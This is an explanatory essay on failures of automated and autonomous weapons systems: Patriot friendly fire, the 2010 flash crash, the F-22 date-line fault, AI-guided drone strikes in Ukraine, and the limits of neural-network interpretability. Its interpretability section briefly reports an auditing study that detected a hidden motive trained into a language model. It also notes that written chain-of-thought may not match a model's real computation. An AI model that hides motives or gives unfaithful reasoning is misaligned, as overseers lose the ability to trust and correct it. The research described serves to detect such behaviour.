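After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had crews put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and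 the missile destroyed the F/A-18. The added safeguard had allowed an order to prepare to trigger a launch, much as Perrow's theory would predict.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary from Central Command. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference, rather than a misread aircraft, created a false track. The Patriot missile flew towards it, and the missile's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

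Theodore Postol, who had also analysed the Patriot's record in 1991, suggested how radars could create such a track. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considers two similar radars that follow the same aircraft. Each sends out pulses and calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If the first radar picks up an echo of the second radar's pulse, it may treat this as a late echo of its own and display a second object farther away. Ignoring the difference between the two radars' distances from the aircraft, a delay of *t* adds

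*ct*/2

to the apparent distance, where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds therefore places the ghost about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. For certain altitudes and distances between radars, its apparent height, speed and descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

This is a guess, as the title indicates. If it is right, both radars may have been working properly, and a test of one battery alone could not have produced the ghost. Agreement between neighbouring batteries would also have been weak evidence of a real missile, because their signals could cause false readings in each other.

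Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit Perrow's theory but argues that the rest was preventable. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army had neither corrected the problem nor told operators about it in training. The encrypted identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

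In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defence. A technical specialist on the later investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Yet Hawley also calls the shoot-downs normal accidents in Perrow's sense. These judgements are compatible because Hawley could foresee that crews who trusted a fallible computer would eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft, but nobody could have predicted the Tornado, the night and the missing codes. Knowing the kind of accident to expect is enough to justify better training or a narrower use of automatic mode, but it does not help a crew recognise the accident when it begins.

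Later changes reduced the risk without removing it. The Army revised its training and the Patriot's software, but Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of the new software. The Defense Science Board's main remedy for the Patriot itself was to give operators more control. That works best when missiles arrive one at a time. Hawley acknowledges that in a mass attack, operators who insist on approving each launch may be overwhelmed.

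A third incident in the same war involved two systems under separate control. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, believing the radar belonged to an enemy battery, destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. Each system had treated the other's behaviour as a threat, although both belonged to the same armed forces.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading is the best-documented case of separately owned programs reacting to one another. In 36 minutes on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by about 9 per cent and then recovered most of the loss. The firms involved had written their programs independently and kept them secret from one another.

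American regulators traced the crash to a single large order. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished selling in about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) recounts that most other participants' programs had automatically stopped trading when prices moved suddenly. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together these stops left the market short of buyers. Once the high-frequency traders reached their own limits, they began to sell too. They also passed contracts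 rapidly back and forth among themselves, which regulators called a "hot potato" effect. This raised the trading volume, so the original program sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows how strong such a loop can become. Let *B* be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute anyway, and suppose that every contract the program sells leads to *k* further trades within the minute. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells

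0.09 × [*B* + (1 + *k*)*s*]

in the next. With *B* at 10,000 and *k* at zero, sales settle at about 990 a minute. With *k* at five they settle at nearly twice that. If *k* is more than about ten, they never settle and keep growing until the order runs out. Someone who tested the selling program alone could not discover this, because *k* depends on how other firms' programs behave.

Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, the price of the contracts dropped by about 3 per cent. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the contracts and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2.45 pm the exchange's software detected the danger and halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price then began to recover.

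Researchers have disputed this account ever since. *The Flash Crash* offers evidence that trading between markets broke down, so sellers in each market could reach only the buyers there. INSEAD Knowledge reports that share prices in different markets had already diverged just before the crash, and that the first stocks affected were the first to fall. In this explanation, the crash came from a failed link between markets, whereas the regulators stressed links that transmitted the fall. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists other explanations, including a vicious circle in which prices became less informative as buyers withdrew. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but whether these orders contributed much to the crash remains disputed.

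Specialists still cannot agree on why the market fell, even with exchange records that time every trade to a fraction of a second. A commander trying to foresee an encounter with an enemy's machines would have far less information.

### When opposing weapons react to each other

Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous weapons set off an escalation that neither government wanted. Suppose two countries send armed drones to patrol the same disputed waters. One country's drones answer any hostile act with one and a half times the force they met. The other country's drones answer with four-fifths of the force they met, and their designers could reasonably call that rule restrained. Over one full exchange, the level of force changes by a factor of

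1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

Suppose two countries' drones respond to each other automatically. The first country's drones answer with 1.5 times the force they meet, and the second country's with 0.8 times. Each exchange then multiplies the force by 1.2, so after 20 exchanges it is 38 times what it was at the start. If the second country's drones answered with half the force they met, the factor would be 0.75 and the fighting would die away. Neither country can tell which will happen from its own rule alone, and each has good reason to keep its rule secret.

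Something as minor as a false radar track might trigger the first shot. People then have time to step in only if the exchanges that follow are slow enough. Twenty exchanges that each take a day give governments almost three weeks to talk, but if each takes half a second, all twenty are over in ten seconds.

Like stock-trading programs, autonomous weapons and cyber systems have different owners and secret rules, and responses that are sensible alone can be harmful in combination. But physical weapons usually interact much more slowly. A drone may need minutes to reach its target, and it can carry only a few munitions, so escalation soon stops unless commanders send more. Governments would also have to decide whether to treat a clash between drones as the start of a war. Autonomous cyber systems resemble trading programs more closely, because they can act within milliseconds and do not run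 out of ammunition.

In other ways the market was safer than a military conflict would be. Trading programs interact every day, so their owners have many chances to learn how other programs behave. Armed forces can rarely rehearse against an enemy's actual software, and an enemy may deliberately provoke a harmful response. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices after the crash.

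The exchange could also halt everyone at once, but rival armed forces have no equivalent. Either side can still reduce the danger on its own by making its weapons respond more weakly or wait for a person, since this lowers the combined factor whatever the other side does, but its weapons may then respond to a real attack too weakly or too late.

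## Conditions the system was not built for

On 10 February 2007, six American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for the Japanese island of Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. As they crossed the International Date Line, their navigation systems failed and their communications deteriorated. One pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, for help, and several tried and failed to restart the systems. The fighters turned back to Hawaii with the help of tanker aircraft.

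Accounts differ on how many fighters were involved. The figure of six comes from The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), which drew on an Air Force colonel's account. Scharre gives eight and FlightGlobal twelve. Twelve may be the size of the whole deployment, since Cole's *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (2007) reported that officials expected twelve aircraft to set out again. Ten of them reached Okinawa a week later, according to Johnson's Air Force news item *Raptors arrive at Kadena*. Johnson dates the problem to 11 February, which was already the date on the far side of the line.

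It is also unclear how dangerous the failure was. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN that the fuel systems had failed too and that the pilots "could have been in real trouble" in bad weather or without their tankers. Cole's article quotes a description of the problem as "a minor issue". Engineers found the cause within hours, and the Air Force corrected the software in about 87 aircraft.

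The Air Force did not say publicly what the cause was. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that it was the change in longitude rather than the change of date. Longitude runs up to 180 degrees west and then continues from 180 degrees east. Suppose a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers and works out an aircraft's movement by subtracting one position from the next. When the aircraft flies from −179.99 to +179.99, it has covered 0.02 degrees, or about two kilometres, but the program calculates

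179.99 − (−179.99) = 359.98 degrees,

which is almost a full circle around the Earth.

Shepperd blamed an error in "a couple lines of the code", as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. If he was right, the F-22s' failure was a software malfunction as well as a result of unexpected conditions. The fault had not appeared while the squadron flew from Virginia and deployed to Alaska. Scharre notes that anyone could have anticipated that a fighter would cross the date line, but the tests did not reveal how the software would react.

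A system whose code contains no errors can also fail in new surroundings. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise tanks using photographs taken in a desert, and an army then uses it in snow. The program may miss a white-painted tank even though every part works as designed. No specification can list everything a weapon might encounter, though the lack of snow photographs could be called a fault in this one.

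### When objects look different or become rarer

Engineers call this problem distribution shift: a difference between the data they used to train or test a system and the data it meets in use. The distribution is the mix of cases, which they can write as

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

where *y* is what an object really is, such as a tank or a tractor, and *x* is the image that the camera records. P(*y*) describes how common each kind of object is. P(*x* | *y*) describes how likely an object of that kind is to produce a particular image. Snow changes the second term, because the same tank now looks different. Moving from a test range full of tanks to a town with very few changes the first, even if every tank looks just as it did before.

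A change in appearance is hard to plan for because its effect depends on images nobody has yet collected. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting program that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the program marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets, Popular Science reported. One possible explanation is that such a program must assign every object it detects to a category it has learned, even if the object belongs to none of them.

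The effect of a change in frequency is easier to calculate. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It scans 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It will flag

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 targets and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 other objects.

That makes about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only 9 per cent of the alarms are correct. The detector is equally good at its task in every row of the table below.

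| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% |

A developer who tested the detector on equal numbers of targets and other objects could truthfully report that 99 per cent of its alarms were correct. The percentage would be much lower over a town, where other objects far outnumber targets, so a commander who expected the test result to hold there would be badly wrong. The same arithmetic applies to the Patriots' launches at friendly aircraft in 2003.

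If a person checks each alarm, 100 false alarms are a burden but not yet a disaster. If a single-use drone attacks the first object it flags, it has about a 9 per cent chance of hitting a real target. Otherwise, it may waste a munition on a rock or hit a school bus, and the detector's error rates cannot be used to predict which.

An operator who knows that targets are rare can make the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other objects and catches 80 per cent of targets. Among the same 10,000 objects, it flags 8 targets and about 10 other things. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the alarms are still false and the detector misses two targets. The operator also has to know roughly how rare targets are, which can change within hours when a convoy leaves or a market opens.

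### Waymo's safety record and a closed motorway

Driverless cars have been tested in everyday conditions far more thoroughly than any autonomous weapon. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

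Yet in the same month California barred the cars from motorways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless motorway rides across the United States for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

A self-driving car can have a good safety record and still behave strangely in rare conditions, because an average mostly reflects common ones. Suppose a car encountered a closed motorway once in every million miles and drove onto it every time. It would do so only 270 times in 270 million miles, and the injury figures would include only the occasions when someone was hurt.

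The average is the right figure for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver, but it is much less useful to a worker standing in a closed lane, who needs to know what the next car will do there. Several cars entered the closure, which also suggests a common-mode failure rather than an isolated error by one vehicle.

### Why war is a hard case

An enemy who discovers what a weapon misreads can produce more of it, whereas roadworks don't change in response to a car's mistakes. UNIDIR's *Known Unknowns*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel quoted in Popular Science, describes conflict environments as "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and says they will always vary more than the limited sample of data engineers use to build and verify a system.

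Hiding and deception both lower the share of correct alarms in the example above, even when nothing inside the weapon has gone wrong. If the enemy hides eight of the ten targets, the detector raises about 2 correct alarms and still raises 100 false ones, so only 2 per cent are correct. If the enemy leaves all ten in view but adds 100 decoys that the camera cannot tell from real targets, the detector also flags 99 of the decoys, and fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms are correct.

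An enemy can also make real targets resemble something harmless. If soldiers travel in civilian vans, a detector built to recognize military trucks will miss them. Its designers could add vans to the target list, but then the weapon would also attack civilians in vans.

False data can mislead a system without changing the scene in front of its camera. Popular Science gives the example of a scouting robot that works out its position from a nearby mobile phone tower. An enemy feeds it a false location, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Holland Michel imagines a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports that an area is likely to have few civilians. Soldiers who act on the report might have no reason to doubt it and no time to check it. Attackers can also alter images to exploit how neural networks process them, and people often don't notice the changes.

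Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for tricking a system by exploiting its predictable behaviour. Commanders therefore want weapons that their own side can predict but the enemy cannot. This is hard to maintain once weapons are captured, because an enemy with an intact one can study what it looks for, then disguise real targets or build decoys.

Training data are also scarce. Waymo can record the streets on which its cars will later drive, but an army cannot collect thousands of pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles in the enemy's own terrain, or any pictures of disguises the enemy has yet to invent. Developers can use old footage, their own vehicles or simulations, but each of these differs from the battlefield in ways that may matter.

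Some military environments are much simpler. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons could probably operate lawfully in limited settings, such as attacks on military vehicles and operations under the sea, where no civilians are present. An autonomous weapon that hunts submarines will encounter fewer kinds of object than a drone over a city. It can still encounter decoys, and a whale or a research vessel would be a problem if its designers had not planned for one.

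### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) report for *The New York Times*, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to the Ukrainian officials and drone experts Kramer interviewed, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Its computer held images of the terrain, so the drone could navigate by landmarks without a human pilot. Near the station, it was to find its exact target by itself. The target was "most likely" the propane tanks, because the drone's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise and attack them.

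The drone did not reach them because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded when it hit a wall, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Nearly all the evidence about how the drone worked comes from Ukraine, which is fighting the country that launched it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It also reports that the Molniyas investigators examined carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can process camera images on board. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the fatal attack was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images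 and the code that listed its types of target.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was piloting the drones by radio, but a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Yet drones also use on-board AI to follow a target that a human pilot has chosen, and investigators have found such modules in several types of Russian weapon. The code is stronger evidence than the module because it could show whether the drone searched for a target itself.

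Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two AI-guided drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The account is credible because the evidence is consistent, but nobody outside Ukraine has published an independent examination of the code.

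### What the operators could have foreseen

The general danger was obvious, since anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect to kill people nearby. If the drone had reached the propane tanks, the fire might have killed more people. The buildings near the station were also foreseeable, because they would appear on an ordinary satellite map.

The weapon was not new to the area either. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) that AI-enabled Molniyas might evade the conventional drone detectors that provide early warning. Radio detectors can't pick up a drone that transmits nothing, so the people below may have less time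 to run.

The operators could not have known which people would be beside that wall, and they probably could not have predicted whether the software would clear the building on that approach, or which tank it would choose if it did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that they selected "a target category, not a victim". This understates their choice, because they also selected the station. Who is responsible for the deaths is a separate question.

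Nobody has published an explanation of why the drone hit the wall. Distribution shift is one possibility. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A simulated street may lack the shadows, cables and gusts of a real one. But a broken control surface could also have caused the crash, or the software could have recognised the tanks and steered straight at them without allowing for the wall.

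The Russian developers may not know either. A drone without a transmitter sends back no video, so they can learn little about why it missed unless they recover its computer. They can launch another wave and count the explosions reported in the news, but this is a slow way to find out which conditions make the drones miss, and each attempt endangers more people.

### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine reportedly used autonomous drones to kill people in a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. The test became public on 10 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets with on-board AI and attacked without anyone approving the strikes. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, at least two people died, all of them combatants.

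The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an interest in presenting the technology as effective. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim. The country does not officially field autonomous weapons, though its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing them in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

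Kokhanovskyy made the result sound entirely predictable. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he told *New Scientist*, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. A weapon with such a crude rule has to find people, but it avoids the difficult problem of telling a soldier from a civilian, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is trying to surrender. The person who chooses the area and the time has to make all of those judgements.

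This is easier to justify on a stretch of front line that civilians have left than in a city such as Zaporizhzhia. Even at the front, the operator would have to be sure that no medic, returning resident or friendly patrol would enter the area after launch. If one did, the drones could work as designed and still kill someone the operator never meant to attack.

It is also doubtful that the drones performed as Kokhanovskyy predicted. Ten drones cannot reliably kill everyone in an area if some people are under cover, and two confirmed deaths would not show that nobody survived. He said there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons used in this way may leave investigators few operator logs or recordings. People could count the bodies afterwards, but without a recording they could not tell whom the drones had overlooked or what the drones had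 mistaken for a person.

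## Why a trained neural network cannot be read like a program

Ukrainian officials said they could read a list of target types in the code of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. If the drone's software used a neural network to recognise those targets, as such software usually does, the officials could not have learned from the list how it distinguished a propane tank from a water tank. That ability would lie in millions of learned numbers, with no record of what each one does.

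Older weapons often follow rules that a programmer wrote. A radar-hunting missile, for example, might attack any signal whose frequency and pulse rate match an entry on a list. Anyone with the code can find that rule, see which radars it covers and work out what deleting an entry would change. A trained network can do the same job without containing any such line of code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

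### How training sets the weights

Suppose a very small network has to recognise hostile radars. Its two inputs are a signal's frequency, *x*₁, and its pulse rate, *x*₂, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and one output, *y*, which should be 1 for a hostile radar and 0 for any other. Partway through training, its nine numbers might be these:

*h*₁ = max(0, 1.5*x*₁ − 1.0*x*₂ + 0.2)

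*h*₂ = max(0, −0.5*x*₁ + 2.0*x*₂ + 0.1)

*y* = 0.6*h*₁ + 0.4*h*₂ − 0.3

The training program takes an example whose right answer is known, such as a hostile radar with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.4, for which the right answer is 1. The hidden units have the values 1.0 and 0.5, so the output is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The program measures the error as the squared difference between the output and the right answer, (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

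Next it calculates how the error would change if each of the nine numbers rose slightly. Raising the 1.5 by a tiny amount raises *h*₁ by 0.8 times that amount and the output by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 times. Near *y* = 0.5, the error falls by one unit for each unit the output rises, so the slope for this weight is −0.48. The program then moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step of 0.05 times the slope, 1.5 becomes 1.524. After all nine changes, the network is

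*h*₁ = max(0, 1.524*x*₁ − 0.988*x*₂ + 0.23)

*h*₂ = max(0, −0.484*x*₁ + 2.008*x*₂ + 0.12)

*y* = 0.65*h*₁ + 0.425*h*₂ − 0.25

and its output for the same radar is 0.66, with an error of 0.11. These changes may have made the output worse for other radars, so the program repeats the procedure over thousands or millions of examples until the average error stops falling. It never records a reason for any number, only that the change reduced the error.

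### A network small enough to read

Nothing in the first version of this network is hidden or random, and anyone can compute its output exactly by hand. But the weight of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. If an engineer doubled all three numbers in the formula for *h*₁ and halved the 0.6 that multiplies *h*₁, the network would still give the same output for every possible radar.

The weights do not even show whether a higher frequency makes a signal look more hostile. For the radar above, raising *x*₁ by 0.1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.57. For a radar with *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0.9, the same change lowers the output from 0.42 to 0.40, because the first hidden unit stays at zero for that radar.

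An engineer can still understand a network this small by working out a formula for each combination of hidden units that are above zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, only three combinations can occur.

| Hidden units above zero | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.7*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ − 0.14 |
| Only the first | 0.9*x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂ − 0.18 |
| Only the second | −0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ − 0.26 |

This does not work for large networks, because each additional hidden unit can double the number of combinations. A network that takes images as input and has 300 hidden units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. An image-recognition network for a drone might have five million weights. Reading them at one per second would take 58 days and would not tell the reader how the network treats propane tanks. Reading the 100 billion weights of a language model at the same rate would take over 3,000 years.

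### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a program reaches its results. A company or government may keep the program secret. The user may lack the expertise to understand it. The difficulty may also come from machine learning itself, because a trained network's calculation does not divide into steps that match human concepts.

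The first two kinds of opacity have ordinary remedies. An inspector can demand the code, or an enemy can capture it, and an army can train its officers or hire specialists. Neither remedy helps with the third kind, in which even the network's designers cannot say why it gave an output. Frequent retraining makes the problem worse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that developers may retrain a system every few weeks or months, so a new version can replace the old one before anyone has finished examining it.

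### Opaque but predictable, understood but unpredictable

People can predict how often a network will err on average without examining its weights or understanding how it works. If it mislabels 2 per cent of 10,000 photographs picked at random from a drone's footage, it will probably mislabel about 2 per cent of the next 10,000 from the same source.

Understanding a system is not necessary for predicting it, and it is not sufficient either. A physicist can write the equations of motion for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, on one sheet of paper and can see every moving part. But when the pendulum swings widely, it is as sensitive to small differences as Lorenz's simulated weather, and any forecast of its position soon fails.

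Unlike the network's tester, the physicist knows how long the forecast will hold. The tester's forecast holds only for photographs like those already tested, and the tester cannot tell from the results which differences matter. Suppose, for example, that engineers test the radar network only on signals with both inputs above 0.6. In that range both hidden units are above zero, so the network follows the first formula in the table. A second network that consisted of that formula alone would get the same score on every test. But for a radar with the lowest frequency and the highest pulse rate, the first network's output is 0.54 and the second's is 0.06.

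Someone who can read the three formulas will notice this without running another test. Nobody can read a network with millions of weights that way, so the difference appears only when the network encounters such a radar. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that two large models may behave identically in tests even though one relies on features that hold up elsewhere and the other on shortcuts that don't. Opacity therefore matters most for a weapon sent into conditions that its testers could not reproduce, because without knowing why it succeeds in tests, they cannot tell where it will fail.

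### What researchers can recover from a large network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs. One obstacle is that a single unit in a large network typically takes part in several unrelated tasks. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a more readable imitation of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It replaces many of the original units with 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas.

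In one experiment, researchers asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. In the imitation of the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

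Such successes are not yet typical. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Other researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce one particular behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The parts left out may be the ones that handle unusual cases, which a commander most needs to know about. Building a readable imitation of a model with nine billion weights can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and the survey describes the method as impractical for the largest models.

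A newer method gives its results in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal state in words, and a second copy to rebuild that state, a long list of numbers, from the words alone. They scored the result as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (variance of the original numbers),

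which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect copy. Their scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

In a test reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions helped an automated auditor discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, though the auditor still failed in most attempts. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions and in fewer than 3 per cent without them.

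These percentages measure different things (prompts, behaviour, internal numbers and audits), so they can't be combined into a single figure for how much of a network people understand. They also come from language models. Circuit research began with image-recognition networks, which are closer to what a drone needs to interpret camera images, but Barez and colleagues found few large-scale studies of modern ones.

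### Why a plausible explanation may be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. First, the explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone alters the parts it identifies as important. Second, those alterations must be of a kind that appeared in the network's training data. For example, if a researcher covers part of a photograph with a black square, and the training data contained no such squares, the network may respond to the square itself. Its output then reveals little about the part underneath.

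People tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, which is a much weaker test than whether it is accurate. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A program marked the areas of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky". A second copy of the photograph, marked with the evidence for "transverse flute", looked almost identical. An officer who saw only the first picture would probably have found it convincing.

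Fluent text can mislead even more easily. A network's internal states can be rebuilt accurately from a written description of them, but this is weak evidence that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated Anthropic's method on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method starts from another language model's guesses about what the internal states represent, and the experimenters deliberately asked for false guesses. After training, 99.3 per cent of the claims in the descriptions were still implausible, yet the states rebuilt from them scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a version that started from guesses that were not deliberately false. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions correctly quoted the last word of the text, which carries much of the information. Anthropic's version for a larger model was more accurate. Its claims about a text's general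 theme were plausible 64 per cent of the time, but its claims about details were plausible only 24 per cent of the time.

Circuits have a similar weakness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scored circuits on a scale where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's performance on a task. A circuit found using arithmetic problems scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on an unrelated language task, as one would hope. But a circuit of the same size, found using an even mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on the language task. A researcher who unknowingly mixed examples of two mechanisms would find one circuit with excellent scores and might mistake it for a single mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites further work in which several different circuits account equally well for the same behaviour.

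Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't solve the problem for AI agents, because the written steps may not match the computation behind the answer. Researchers can compare the two by tracing the model's internals, but *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long, which is when an operator would most want the check.

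### Whether operators need explanations

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood, a philosopher, thinks they overrate it. Most autonomous weapons in use when he wrote followed clear targeting rules. Close-in defence guns, for example, react mainly to an object's speed and heading. These weapons contain little or no AI, so there is nothing opaque to explain. A soldier needs to know when such a weapon works and when it doesn't, and learns this through training and experience.

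Wood extends the argument to opaque weapons. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might meet an object, so it would be incomplete or too long to use. A supervisor in combat has a similar problem, because an explanation short enough to read in time would omit subtle factors. Explanations may even do harm if they lead commanders to think that anyone can operate the system without getting to know it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Wood suggests that soldiers should treat opaque systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs, learning to anticipate their behaviour through long practice together.

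One reply is that the weapons have changed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers still fail to distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those that run on modern AI, which may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Wood's claim about simple weapons may be right but apply to a shrinking share of what armies use. It already doesn't cover a drone that searches camera images for fuel tanks.

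Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* raises a legal objection, arguing that commanders cannot exercise the reasonable judgement that the law of war requires if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected a target. This seems too strong, because commanders rely on subordinates and dogs without being able to inspect their brains, and they can judge a weapon reasonably from its record in similar conditions. The objection is stronger when no such record exists.

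The comparison with dogs is also weakest here. A handler may work with one dog for years and see each of its mistakes, but the operator of a single-use drone that sends back no video sees almost none of the drone's mistakes. A software update may also change the drone's behaviour overnight.

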